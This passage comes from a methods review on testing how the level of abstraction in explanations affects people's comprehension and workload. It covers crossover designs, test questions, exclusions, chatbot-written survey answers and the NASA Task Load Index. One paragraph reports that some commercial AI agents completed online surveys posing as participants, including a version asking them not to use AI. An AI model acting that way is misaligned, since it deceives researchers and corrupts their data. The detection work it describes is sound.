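Johnson and colleagues concluded that order mattered more than the tools. They may be right, but the ten people in the top row may also have been better at the task. If the early version had taught people a lot, those in the bottom row should have improved sharply when they reached it, but they gained only six points.

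It is safer to decide before the study whether to use the data from the second session than to test for carry-over and drop that session if the test finds any. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (2023) traces the testing procedure to a 1965 paper and reports later criticism of it. The test often misses real carry-over, and choosing the analysis based on its result can produce too many false positives. Many researchers don't address carry-over at all. In the review by Frattini and colleagues, only about 3 per cent of the experiments included it in the statistical model.

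A crossover could use different material for each level, such as flowers for one and cacti for another, so that nobody would already know the answers. Saribatur and colleagues used three domains because learning one rule can make it harder to learn the next in the same domain. Habits would still carry over, though. A person who learned from detailed explanations to look at the habitat might keep looking at it.

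The experimenter also has to rotate the material, since one set may be harder. In the main experiment by Johnson and colleagues, participants judged 41 per cent of the warnings correctly in one set and 64 per cent in the other, a much larger gap than the one between the two versions of the tool. Their design used four sequences that combined each version with each set and each order, so the harder set affected both versions about equally.

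Participants can also see two levels side by side, which suits questions about preference because people can point to what they like or miss. This format is unsuitable for a comprehension test, since anyone who sees both versions has all the details of the more detailed one.

Showing each person only one level therefore seems the best default for testing comprehension. The experimenter can still show the other level at the end and ask which one people prefer, since this can no longer affect their comprehension answers. A crossover design is easier to defend for short-lived reactions, such as how anxious a passenger feels on each ride, although people may compare each ride with the one before when rating it.

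### Fixed detail or detail on request

Many products let readers choose the level of abstraction by showing a summary with a button for more detail. An experiment on such a product tests whether having the option helps, not whether the detail itself helps. Two studies from 2026 show how hard it is to separate the two effects.

*Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for reading mathematical proofs. The reader can pick a number, see each step worked out for that number, and click on an expression to find the steps it depends on. Sixteen computer science students used this tool for one pair of theorems and read plain written proofs, with the Gemini chatbot beside them, for another pair. The students used the tools in different orders but saw the theorems in the same order. They then answered questions from memory, and a grader who did not know which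 tool they had used scored the answers from 0 to 3. The average score was 2.59 after the explorable proofs and 1.67 after the plain ones (p = 0.001).

This large difference can't be attributed to the level of abstraction, because the written proof was equally detailed in both conditions. The explorable version added worked examples and links, while the plain version came with a chatbot that could produce similar material on request. Kambhamettu and colleagues list several possible causes. The explorable version may have been more engaging because it was new, its examples were shorter than the chatbot's answers, and the links may have made the proof's structure clearer. It was also faster to use. Students looked at an average of 10.8 examples in the explorable version but asked the chatbot only 2.8 questions.

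The main experiment by Johnson and colleagues had 24 participants. In the older version of their tool, the reader chose a beginner, intermediate or advanced explanation, and the tool rewrote the whole text to match. The newer version opens with a one-sentence summary, followed by sections on what the problem is, why it matters, where it is and how to fix it. A technical "deep dive" stays hidden until the reader asks for it.

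Participants gave the newer version a higher usability score, 85.0 out of 100 compared with 77.3 (p = 0.011). They were about as accurate with either version at judging whether warnings were real (0.53 and 0.46, p = 0.59). They proposed a correct fix for 41 per cent of the real problems with the newer version and 19 per cent with the older one, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.069).

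Both versions let readers control the detail, so the study does not compare fixed with adjustable explanations. The newer version also differed in its layout and in how it got its content, which was by looking up the rule behind each warning and reading the programmer's own code. Johnson and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of these two changes. They would have had to test each layout with each method of writing the explanations, which would have roughly doubled the number of sessions or participants.

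Click records are useful but ambiguous. Only 6 of the 16 participants with usable records opened the deep dive, which Johnson and colleagues take as a sign that the short version was usually enough. However, participants had only 15 minutes for five warnings, and most ran out of time, so some may have skipped the extra detail because they were in a hurry.

Some participants may not know what to ask for. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers people's questions about automatically generated plans. In a pilot study, lay users often struggled to think of questions, and they used the explanations less than the researchers had intended. The researchers then added suggested questions. If a study relies on participants to request detail and few of them do, it shows little about whether the detail would have helped.

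A better test would use the same text throughout and assign people at random to one of three groups:

- The first group sees only the summary.
- The second sees the summary and all the details.
- The third sees the summary and can open the details.

Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of the details, and comparing the second and third shows the effect of having to ask for them. Each person in a fourth group could receive exactly the details that someone in the third group opened, without choosing them. Any difference between the third and fourth groups would come from choosing the details.

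### Questions that suit one level

The choice of questions can decide which level wins. Take two people who read about the scented flower that grows in water. One gets the full explanation and the other the abstract one, which omits the leaves and gives the habitat as "water or mud". They then answer two questions:

| Question | Full explanation | Abstract explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Did this flower grow in mud? | No | Impossible to tell |
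| Would a flower with spiky leaves and a large head have a scent if it grew in mud? | Impossible to tell | Yes |

The first question is about a detail and favours the full explanation, while the second is about the general rule and favours the abstract one. Suppose a test has eight questions like the first and two like the second, and readers who don't know an answer guess correctly half the time. Readers of the full explanation will average 9 out of 10 and readers of the abstract one 6. With two questions about details and eight about the rule, the scores swap, even though the explanations and the readers are the same.

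The experimenter should therefore choose the questions before collecting data and include both kinds, plus some that people can answer from either version. How many of each kind to include depends on what the explanation is for.

Saribatur and colleagues tested participants only on new cases, so their finding that clustering reduced mistakes is about learning a rule. It doesn't show whether clustering makes people forget details. During the learning phase, every participant also saw a table with all the attributes of each specimen. This was a sensible precaution because it gave all four groups the same facts about the examples, so only the explanations differed.

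The proof study shows the value of using several kinds of task. Besides asking questions, Kambhamettu and colleagues had students sort the scrambled steps of a proof. Students put 59 per cent of the steps in the right place after using the explorable proofs and 64 per cent after the plain proofs. This difference was not significant, so the researchers would have found no benefit if they had used only the sorting task.

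The balance of correct answers also affects the choice of task. In the study by Saribatur and colleagues, half of the test specimens had the property in question. People classified 82 per cent of these correctly, but only 70 per cent of the others, so a test made up mostly of specimens with the property would have made every explanation look better. Johnson and colleagues similarly mixed real and false warnings so that participants could not do well by dismissing them all.

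The task also has to fit the time available. In the experiment by Johnson and colleagues, a typical judgement took 3.5 minutes, so judging five warnings would typically take longer than the 15 minutes allowed. Participants completed only 124 of 240 possible judgements, and the researchers concluded that their accuracy result was uninformative. Timing a few people on the task beforehand would probably have revealed the problem.

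### Lay people and experts

Readers' ability to fill the gaps in an abstract explanation, such as the shortened proof about illegal fishing, depends on what they already know. Results from one group therefore can't replace results from a group with different knowledge, and the participants should resemble the people who will use the explanations.

Experts may disagree about which level of abstraction is best. Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues (2022), in *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies*, interviewed ten people who often work with description logics. These are formal languages for defining concepts and deriving what follows from the definitions, for example that every sebaceous gland is a holocrine gland. The participants said which proof in each pair was easier to understand.

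In one task, participants saw a detailed proof and a condensed one that hid many of the smaller steps. Six found the condensed proof easier, one found the detailed proof easier and three saw no difference. This is weak evidence for condensing, because if the seven people with a preference had chosen at random, they would have split at least this unevenly about one time in eight.

Another task gave the opposite result. Seven of the ten participants found the steps easier to follow in a proof from the standard tool, ELK, than in a condensed proof, and two preferred the condensed one. They also disagreed about whether a long proof with simple steps is easier than a short one with difficult steps. Some said a short proof gives a better overview. Alrabbaa and colleagues concluded that the best method is often subjective. The interviews recorded opinions rather than performance, and because all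 the participants were experts, the results can't show how lay people would differ.

In another task, all ten participants preferred a proof made by the "detailed" method because it was shorter and simpler than the alternative. A method's name evidently doesn't show how much detail a particular proof contains, so the experimenter has to check each one.

Participants' knowledge can vary widely within one study. Of the 24 participants in the security study, 12 had less than a year's experience with the programming language and 14 had never used a tool of this kind. If chance puts most of the experienced people in one group, their experience may make that group's explanations look better. The experimenter can give a short knowledge test before the study, sort people by level, and then assign them to groups at random within each level. The experimenter can also invent a domain, so that no participant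 has prior knowledge of it.

### Checks and exclusions

Researchers often exclude participants who were not paying attention or did not understand the instructions. For a fair comparison, this check must be based on the instructions, which are the same for everyone, and not on the explanations. If the experimenter excludes people who misunderstood the explanation they were given, most of the worst explanation's failures are removed from the data, and it may look as good as the best.

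Rules for excluding people who answer too quickly need similar care. Abstract explanations can make people faster, so a single minimum time might wrongly exclude more people from the abstract group. Saribatur and colleagues instead compared each person with their own group's average, and removed two people whose answering times were more than three standard deviations below it. As with the questions, the experimenter should write down these rules before looking at the results.

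People who leave early are harder to deal with. In the same study, 157 people started and 103 finished. The analysis included 19 people for the full explanations, 19 for clustering, 15 for removal and 44 for both combined. Saribatur and colleagues attribute this imbalance to how their survey assigned people as they arrived. Giving everyone an equal chance of each group would almost never produce a group of 44, so either the assignment favoured one group or more people dropped out of the others. Uneven dropout would matter because, if the least patient readers had given up on the longer explanations, the people left in those groups would have been unusually persistent. Reporting how many people started and finished in each group would settle the question. Assigning people in small blocks, each with one place per group, keeps the numbers even.

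### Answers written by AI

Participants recruited online can now ask a chatbot to answer for them. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, two websites where people take part in studies for pay. They flagged participants who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it. In the standard version of the survey, they flagged 8 per cent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 per cent on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm individual cases, but detection errors are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

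Researchers often notice AI-generated answers in their data. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from online workers. Of these 100, 44 had noticed AI-generated answers, and 13.6 per cent of those 44 had kept them in their data without treating them differently.

AI-written answers can hide a difference between levels of abstraction, because a chatbot can process a long explanation as easily as a short one. Suppose people who answer without AI score 20 points higher with one level than with another, while those who use AI do equally well with both. If 8 per cent of each group use AI, the measured difference falls to 18.4 points, and if 83.7 per cent do, it falls to about 3. AI use may also differ between groups, since more people might paste a long explanation into a chatbot than a short one.

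The usual checks catch only some of these participants. Xu and Malkin included a multiple-choice comprehension question that current chatbots answered correctly, but only 67.4 per cent of the suspected AI users got it right, compared with 90.9 per cent of the others. The suspected users probably used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. A comprehension check is still worth including, although most of the suspected users would pass it. Screening for fast responses would not help, because the suspected users were not significantly faster than the others and typically took longer.

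Attempts to stop participants from using AI have had mixed results. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin flagged 8 per cent of participants for AI use in one group and none in a group they had asked not to use it, but with 50 people in each group this difference could be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, they tried to block copying and pasting, but estimated that at least 27.5 per cent of participants still used AI. They also found that 29.4 per cent gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

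Software agents that fill in a survey on their own are a further risk. Xu and Malkin found no sign of them in their 2025 data, so they tested three commercial agents in February 2026. Gemini refused to complete the survey in all 90 attempts. Claude completed some versions but refused in all 30 attempts at the version that included a request not to use AI. Perplexity completed that version in 7 of 30 attempts. Companies change these products quickly, and participants can write more cunning instructions than the researchers did, so an experimenter shouldn't rely on agents to refuse.

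Researchers are developing ways to detect agents. In *FP-Agent* (2026), typing, scrolling and mouse movements reliably separated seven agents from human users. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) proposes showing a number that has the same texture as its background and is visible only because it moves differently. These methods target software that takes the survey by itself and would not catch a person who copies answers from a chatbot.

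AI use may be especially hard to detect in an experiment on abstraction, because participants often only click on answers and leave no pasted text. One or two open questions are worth adding, such as asking people to explain in their own words why the car stopped. Xu and Malkin also recommend asking participants not to use AI, asking afterwards whether they did, recording when they copy and paste, and avoiding Mechanical Turk. The experimenter should report the number of flagged people in each group. A small study can use supervised sessions instead. Kambhamettu and colleagues met each student in a one-hour video call, which makes it much harder to consult a chatbot unnoticed.

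## Measuring comprehension

To measure comprehension, an experimenter asks participants questions with known answers and counts how many they get right. Asking people whether they understood is easier but much less reliable. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how an AI would classify curves. Highlighting on each curve was meant to show which part had decided the classification. In the group with the least accurate highlighting, 37 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but the group's predictions were right only 52.5 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

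### Transfer tasks

In a transfer task, people study explained examples and then judge new cases without an explanation. The score is the share of correct answers. In the plant and mushroom experiment by Saribatur and colleagues, each person chose between two answers for each of 18 new specimens, so someone who guessed would get 9 right on average and have only about a 5 per cent chance of getting 13 or more. With six questions, about one guesser in nine would get at least five right, so a short test is weak evidence of how well any one person understood.

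Participants in that experiment could also choose "I don't know", which is awkward to score. If two people each know 10 of the 18 answers, one who guesses the remaining eight will score 14 on average, while one who chooses "I don't know" for them will score 10. If a short, confident explanation makes people more willing to guess, it will seem to teach them more. Requiring an answer to every question avoids this problem.

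A transfer score also depends on memory, because people no longer have the explanation when they take the test. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, let students study 16 examples but not look back at them during the test, and some found it hard to retain what they had learned. An abstract explanation might therefore do better only because it is easier to remember. The experimenter could check this by letting half of each group keep the explained examples in view during the test. If the advantage disappears for those people, memory was probably the reason.

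People can also do well on a transfer task without learning the rule, by picking whatever looks most like the examples. The test should include cases where this strategy fails. If the studied flower grows in water and has a large head, one test flower could match it in everything except head size, and so look very similar but have no scent.

### Simulation tasks

In a simulation task, the right answer is whatever the system outputs, even when the system is wrong. Participants who can do the system's task themselves may therefore score well without knowing how the system works. Hase and Bansal asked students to predict whether a model would label film reviews positive or negative. The model was right about 81 per cent of the time, so a student who judged every review correctly could have matched it on about 81 per cent of them. The researchers therefore chose test reviews so that the model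 was wrong about half of them, which reduced the score for this strategy to about 50 per cent.

They also measured what students could do without explanations. The students first saw the 16 examples with the model's outputs and made predictions for new cases. Then they saw the same examples with explanations and made the same predictions again. The score was the gain in accuracy. The study covered five kinds of explanation and two models, one for film reviews and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. When results from the simulation and counterfactual tasks were pooled, only one of the ten combinations of explanation and model produced a significant gain. Students improved by 11.25 percentage points (p = 0.014) on the income model when the explanation listed the most influential features with their weights. Only about four students took the test for each combination,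 so the other explanations may have helped too.

Hase and Bansal attribute any gain in the second round of the simulation task to the explanations, but by then students had also studied the examples twice and answered every question once. A control group that studies the examples again without explanations would show how much of the gain comes from practice.

Some explanations reveal the model's output. The feature lists included the model's predicted probability, so students could have read the output from the list if they had seen it for a test case. Hase and Bansal therefore explained only the examples, not the test cases.

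In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) kept the explanation on the screen while participants answered questions. Participants read rules about what an alien liked to eat in different circumstances, then chose food that would satisfy it. Any choice that fitted the rules counted as correct. Each question was about a different alien, so remembering earlier rules did not help. This method tests whether people can apply an explanation while reading it, so it suits explanations for an engineer who can consult them at work. It would be a poor test of explanations for a passenger who hears a sentence once and has to remember it.

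High simulation scores do not always mean that people know the rule. In the study by Baer and colleagues, 23 of the 51 people who saw fully accurate highlighting predicted at least 16 of 20 classifications correctly. Fewer than 1 per cent of guessers would do that well. Only 12 of the 23 could name the pattern behind the classifications, which was whether the highlighted part contained a peak or a trough. Nine described something else, and two reported no pattern. These 11 may have learned to associate certain shapes with certain answers, or known the rule but struggled to put it into words.

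The average can also be misleading. The group with accurate highlighting averaged 69 per cent, but its members' scores clustered either at high accuracy or near chance. A level of abstraction that helps a few people a lot can produce the same average as one that helps everyone slightly, so the experimenter should plot individual scores.

### Counterfactual tasks

In a counterfactual task, participants predict what happens to the output when an input changes. Researchers usually describe the change and ask whether the output would stay the same. The output should change in about half of the questions, as it did in Hase and Bansal's study, so that people can't do well by always giving the same answer.

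In another version, described in *Rules or Weights?* (2026), the participant has to find a change that produces a different output. A correct answer is harder to guess, but there may be many of them, so the experimenter has to run each participant's answer through the system.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a baseline without explanations in this kind of task. The predictor sees a question, a language model's answer and an altered question, and predicts the model's answer to the altered question. The predictor then repeats the prediction with an explanation of the original answer. The difference in accuracy measures how much the explanation helps beyond the original answer alone.

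Scores on different tasks are hard to compare unless the experimenter accounts for guessing. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and colleagues (2025) tested 271 people on a system that recommends restaurants to groups of friends. One version chose the restaurant with the highest total rating. Participants saw no explanation, a one-sentence explanation, or a one-sentence explanation with a chart. They then answered two simulation questions, two counterfactual questions and two error-detection questions, which asked whether a given recommendation was correct.

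Error detection had two possible answers, while the other tasks had at least four. A simple correction puts them on the same scale:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

A corrected score of 0 means that people did no better than guessing, and 1 means that they made no mistakes. For the group without explanations, assuming four options in the simulation and counterfactual tasks, the results are:

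| Task | Average score | Chance | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error detection | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Simulation | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactual | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Error detection looks easier than simulation before the correction but not after it. The counterfactual task is harder either way. It also took nearly two minutes per question, about twice as long as simulation, probably because people had to work out several recommendations in a row. Low scores on this task may therefore partly reflect how much work people were willing to do.

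Waterschoot and colleagues averaged all six answers for their main analysis and found no significant effect of explanations (p = 0.23). They recommend analyzing the tasks separately as well, which is good advice for research on abstraction because an average could hide both effects if an abstract explanation improves simulation but makes counterfactual questions harder.

Counterfactual questions can be unrealistic. Hase and Bansal changed words in film reviews automatically, which produced sentences such as "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." They kept such sentences because the model would still have to respond to them, but a person may find it hard to reason about a review that makes no sense.

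The questions can also go beyond what the explanation covers. One explanation gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason for a positive label, and students had to predict the label for a version of the review where "teary" replaced "bittersweet". The explanation did not help because it depended on a word that was no longer in the review.

Removing details from an explanation can cause a similar problem. Someone who read a version of the flower explanation that omitted the spiky leaves would probably expect a flower with smooth leaves to keep its scent. Asking participants about such flowers is a good way to find out what they misunderstand when a detail is removed, but these questions only matter if smooth-leaved flowers could turn up in practice.

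### Scoring a free description

Participants can also describe in their own words how the system works. Kulesza and colleagues used this approach in 2013 with a program that recommended songs. The program chose artists by finding listeners with similar tastes, then used 100 decision trees to choose songs. A decision tree is a flow chart of questions, here about features such as tempo and loudness.

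The 17 participants, none of whom had a background in computer science, listened to up to eight recommended songs and could consult explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked why they thought the program had picked it, and they answered a questionnaire at the end. The researchers varied two properties of the explanations:

- **Soundness.** The soundest explanations described the real 100 trees. A less sound version described one tree that approximated them, and the least sound described a tree with only one feature.
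- **Completeness.** The most complete explanations showed all 15 similar listeners, the program's certainty and a chart of the whole process. The least complete showed five listeners and neither of the other items.

One group got explanations high in both properties, and another got explanations medium in both. The remaining two groups got explanations high in one property and low in the other.

The researchers scored understanding by counting correct statements, subtracting incorrect ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. A statement counted as correct if it named a song feature that the program used or said that the program combined several features, and as incorrect if it named a feature that the program didn't use. Each type of statement could count only once per song, which limited the benefit of repetition.

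Three of the four highest scores, including the best, 8.4, came from the group with sound and complete explanations. The medium group and the group with sound but incomplete explanations had some of the lowest scores. The conclusion that completeness mattered more than soundness is plausible but far from certain, because each group had only four or five people, so one or two quick learners could have produced the pattern. The more complete explanations also included different kinds of material. The chart of the whole process may have been especially useful, since half of the participants who referred to it described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet.

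Simplifying at the expense of soundness had mixed effects. People who saw the one-feature trees with otherwise complete explanations felt they gained the most for their effort, but the three participants who trusted the explanations least were also in this group. One of the three couldn't understand why the program's explanations were always about loudness alone.

Free descriptions reveal false beliefs that a test with fixed answers would miss. Every participant assumed at some point that the program used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice. One read the complete list of features several times and still asked whether the program knew the lyrics.

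Scoring participants by subtracting their errors from their correct statements can hide large differences between them. Someone who makes three correct statements and no mistakes gets the same score as someone who makes eight correct statements and five mistakes. Counting statements also tends to favour detailed explanations, because they give people more facts to repeat.

A short checklist would be fairer in an experiment on abstraction. For the flowers, participants could get one point for the habitat and another for the size of the head, with mistakes recorded separately. Readers of the full and abstract explanations could then reach the same maximum score.

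Two people should score the descriptions without knowing which explanation each participant read. In the music study, two researchers agreed on 83 per cent of the codes in two transcripts, and one of them then coded most of the rest alone. In the study by Baer and colleagues, two people coded all 200 descriptions. They initially agreed on 86.5 per cent, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.745 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and settled their disagreements by discussion.

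### Two experiments with logic programs

Saribatur and colleagues ran two experiments on removal and clustering, with nearly the same procedure but different results. In each of three domains, participants studied two explained examples that had a certain property. They then judged, without explanations, whether six new specimens shown in random order had it; three of the six did. Both experiments had four groups: full explanations, clustering, removal, and both clustering and removal.

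Saribatur, Langer and colleagues reported the first experiment in *Towards Observing the Effect of Abstraction on Understandability of Explanations* (2025). The second experiment, in 2026, used neutral properties and recruited people through Prolific.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 71 students | 99 people online (as stated) |
| Average age | 23.1 | 35.9 |
| Property to judge | "Dangerous" in every domain | Scent, tolerance or slow growth |
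| Effect on accuracy | F = 0.74, p = 0.53 | F = 2.72, p = 0.049 |
| Effect on confidence | F = 0.19, p = 0.91 | F = 1.58, p = 0.19 |

F compares the differences between groups with the differences among people in the same group. If the type of explanation has no effect, F should be around 1.

Saribatur and colleagues suspect that the word "dangerous" undermined the first experiment, because people may have chosen it to be on the safe side. Some participants complained about the label. Anyone who always answers "dangerous" gets exactly half the answers right whatever the explanation, so this habit would shrink any difference between groups. The researchers also suggest that the full explanations may already have been easy enough. With about 18 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

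The neutral labels may have helped, but the second experiment also had older participants, who were recruited online. Its published example shows only a table of attributes, whereas the first experiment included pictures. An experimenter could test the effect of the label itself by randomly assigning people to "dangerous" or a neutral word within one experiment.

Even with neutral labels, people did better on specimens that had the property, perhaps because they had studied only examples that had it. The experimenter should therefore report accuracy separately for specimens with and without the property.

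The participant counts in the 2026 paper are inconsistent. It reports a sample of 99, but the group sizes (19, 19, 15 and 44) sum to 97, as do the gender counts, and subtracting the five excluded people from the 103 who finished gives 98. The discrepancy is small, but with a p-value of 0.049, one or two people could change whether the result is significant.

The evidence for differences between particular groups is also weak. People who read clustered explanations were more accurate than people who read full ones (p = 0.009), and so were people who read explanations with both changes (p = 0.016). Neither p-value is below the Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 0.0083, which is the usual 0.05 divided by the six possible pairs of the four groups.

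The p-values appear to be uncorrected, since an ordinary test of two groups of 19 gives 0.009 for the reported statistic. If the researchers had planned only to compare each abstract version with the full one, they would have made three comparisons with a threshold of 0.0167, and both results would fall just below it. The hypotheses concern abstract versus full explanations, but the researchers don't report limiting their comparisons to these three.

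The estimated benefit of clustering is large, at about 0.9 standard deviations. The true benefit is probably smaller, because small studies that only just reach significance tend to overestimate effects. Some of the benefit may also come from the extra information in the clusters.

Removal alone had no significant effect on accuracy, but that group had only 15 people, too few to conclude that removal doesn't help or that it helps less than clustering. The second conclusion would also require a direct comparison of the two groups, and Saribatur and colleagues report no significant difference between them.

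They also conclude that removal makes people faster, which goes somewhat beyond their results. The only significant differences in answering time were that the group with both changes was faster than the group with full explanations (p = 0.018) and the group with clustering alone (p = 0.017). The second comparison supports the conclusion, because those explanations differ only in removal. However, the group with removal alone was not significantly faster than the group with full explanations. Removal therefore saved time when the explanations were also clustered, but it remains unclear whether it does so by itself.

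Participants had some sense of how well they were doing, since their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 when they were right and 69 when they were wrong. But confidence did not differ significantly between groups, so it did not reflect the difference in accuracy between explanations and could not replace testing.

Together, the experiments provide weak evidence that clustering improves comprehension. The type of explanation accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in accuracy in 2025 and 8 per cent in 2026. Chance alone would produce 3 or 4 per cent on average. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, gives a combined p-value of about 0.12 for the two accuracy results. That calculation treats the experiments as equally sound, which gives the second too little weight if the label ruined the first. A third experiment with neutral labels, equal groups and one comparison chosen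 in advance would be more informative than further analysis of these two.

### Experiments with grouped rewards

The logic-program experiments compared four versions of an explanation. In 2023, Sanneman and colleagues tested a wider range. They grouped squares or colours in ways that varied in complexity (how many bits a group's label provides about an item) and distortion (how badly the group predicts the item's reward). They measured understanding in two ways.

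For the feature-ranking score, participants ranked items by reward. The researchers split the ranking into comparisons between pairs and checked it against the true one:

feature ranking = comparisons in both rankings / comparisons in either ranking

If squares A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the true ranking contains three comparisons: A above B, A above C, and B above C. A participant who ranks them A, C, B agrees with the first two but puts C above B. The two rankings contain four distinct comparisons in total and share two of them, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5. Getting one of the three comparisons wrong therefore halves the score.

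Grouping limits how high the score can go. If the explanation puts B and C in one group, even a perfect reader can only rank them as equal. With this tie counted as a comparison, the score is again 0.5. The measure therefore partly reflects the information in the explanation, as well as what people understood. Participants could see the explanation while they ranked the items, so they did not have to remember it.

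The best-demonstration score measures whether people can use what they know. Participants chose a path across a grid to collect as much reward as possible. The formula compares the reward from their path with the best and worst possible rewards:

best demonstration = 1 − (best − participant's) / (best − worst)

If the best path earns 6, the worst earns −2 and the participant's path earns 4, the score is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. Scores range from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best. A random path usually falls in between, so a participant can possibly get a middling score without any understanding.

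Participants in the grid experiment saw one grid with random rewards and one with steadily falling rewards. In the colour experiment, the rewards changed with the amount of blue, either smoothly or in jumps. Each experiment had 45 people after exclusions. Participants also rated their mental effort with a standard questionnaire.

The table shows rank correlations, which run from −1 (one measure always falls as the other rises) to 1 (both always rise together). Correlations listed without a p-value are significant at p < 0.001.

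| Task | Feature ranking and distortion | Best demonstration and distortion | Mental effort and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random rewards | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid, steady rewards | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (p = 0.13) |
| Colours, smooth rewards | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (p = 0.06) |
| Colours, rewards in jumps | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (p = 0.11) |

In both grids, understanding fell clearly as distortion rose. The correlation of −0.97 is unusually strong for a measure of human performance, probably because people could read the ranking directly from the explanation.

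Mental effort rose significantly with complexity in the grid with random rewards but not in the other grid. The correlation in the second grid was 0.23, which with 45 people is compatible with a true value from about −0.07 to 0.49, so an effect may well exist. When the researchers analysed both grids together and allowed for people's different baselines, the relationship was significant. The same was true of the two colour tasks.

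For colours, only feature ranking was reliably related to distortion; best demonstration was not, even with both tasks combined (p = 0.12). Sanneman and colleagues give two likely reasons. First, some people found the best path by luck even though their explanation was uninformative. Second, the explanation showed the rewards on a colour chart, so people had to look up each colour and transfer its reward to a separate grid, whereas in the grid experiment it showed the rewards of the squares themselves. This extra step may have been the obstacle, so a low score may not mean that people had misunderstood the rewards.

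The experiments varied complexity and distortion separately, but the researchers related understanding only to distortion and mental effort only to complexity. They did not report whether a more detailed grouping helps or hinders understanding when distortion stays the same, which is the most important question for choosing a level of abstraction. An analysis that includes both properties could answer it, perhaps even with the existing data.

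## Measuring ease of use and mental effort

An explanation can teach people what they need to know and still be slow or tiring to use. Experimenters measure ease of use by asking people how hard a task was or by timing them. Both methods can mislead when one explanation is shorter than the other. People may find the short one easy because it leaves out the hard part, or finish it quickly because they skimmed it.

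### The Task Load Index

The standard questionnaire on mental effort is the NASA Task Load Index, which NASA developed for aviation in the 1980s. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), nearly 10 per cent of the 2024 papers at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction, used the index.

The index has two parts. People first rate a task on six scales from 0 to 100. They then see all 15 possible pairs of scales and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The manual by NASA gives the formula:

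overall score = sum of (rating × times chosen) / 15

Here are invented answers from someone who has just used a detailed explanation to classify flowers:

| Scale | What it asks about | Rating | Times chosen | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, remembering, searching | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Effort | How hard the person had to work | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Performance | Success, from 0 (good) to 100 (poor) | 30 | 3 | 90 |
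| Temporal demand | Time pressure | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Frustration | Irritation, stress, discouragement | 35 | 1 | 35 |
| Physical demand | Pushing, pulling, moving | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 240 | 15 | 795 |

The overall score is 795/15, or 53. Many researchers skip the pairs and average the six ratings, which gives 240/6, or 40. This shortcut is called the raw index.

A gap of this size also occurs in practice. In *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) had seven people complete the full procedure after reading a chart. The average score was 65.29 with weights and 51.81 without, so a weighted score from one paper can't be compared with a raw score from another.

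It is unclear whether the weights are worth collecting. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, counted 29 studies comparing the weighted and raw versions. Some found the raw index more sensitive, some less sensitive and some equally sensitive, and Hart concluded that "it seems you can take your pick". In the survey by Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, the full procedure took a median of 156 seconds, compared with 81 for the raw index, and people found the full procedure more frustrating. Only 20 people completed that survey, but the extra time is unsurprising because collecting weights adds a step.

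The weights also have a technical fault. *Weight watchers* points out that people can't say that two scales matter equally, and that consistent choices always put a third of the total weight on the top scale. In the example, mental demand gets 5 of the 15 points even if the person thinks it mattered only slightly more than effort. The raw index therefore seems good enough for comparing levels of abstraction.

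Averaging can still hide what the experimenter wants to know. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) lists the ratings of 18 people on scales from 0 to 21. One person rated mental demand 20 and effort 21, but their overall score was only 8.17 because their other four ratings were 5 or lower. *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* questions whether combining the ratings makes sense. An average treats ten extra points of frustration as equal to ten extra points of time pressure, though there is no obvious reason they should be equal.

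Mental demand is the most relevant scale for an explanation that people read on a screen. An experimenter can name it in advance as the main measure and also report the others. Testing all six scales and picking out the significant results would require a Bonferroni correction.

Measuring mental demand, effort and frustration on separate scales can show how explanation formats differ. In the egg-cooker experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues found that explanations in every format lowered mental demand, but effort fell significantly only with the rules and the bar chart, and frustration only with the rules.

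The performance scale needs a clear label because it runs from good to poor, and NASA warns in its instructions that this order has confused people. If the person in the example took 100 to mean complete success and marked 70 instead of 30, the raw index would rise from 40 to about 47 even though the task felt the same. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) describes a simple remedy, a note telling participants that "perfect" is on the left.

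That study also used scales from 1 to 7, and researchers often change the index in other ways. *NeuroViz* (2026) averages only four scales, leaving out physical demand and performance. Leaving out the same two scales in the flower example would raise the raw index from 40 to 51. A paper should therefore state which scales it used, their range and whether it weighted them.

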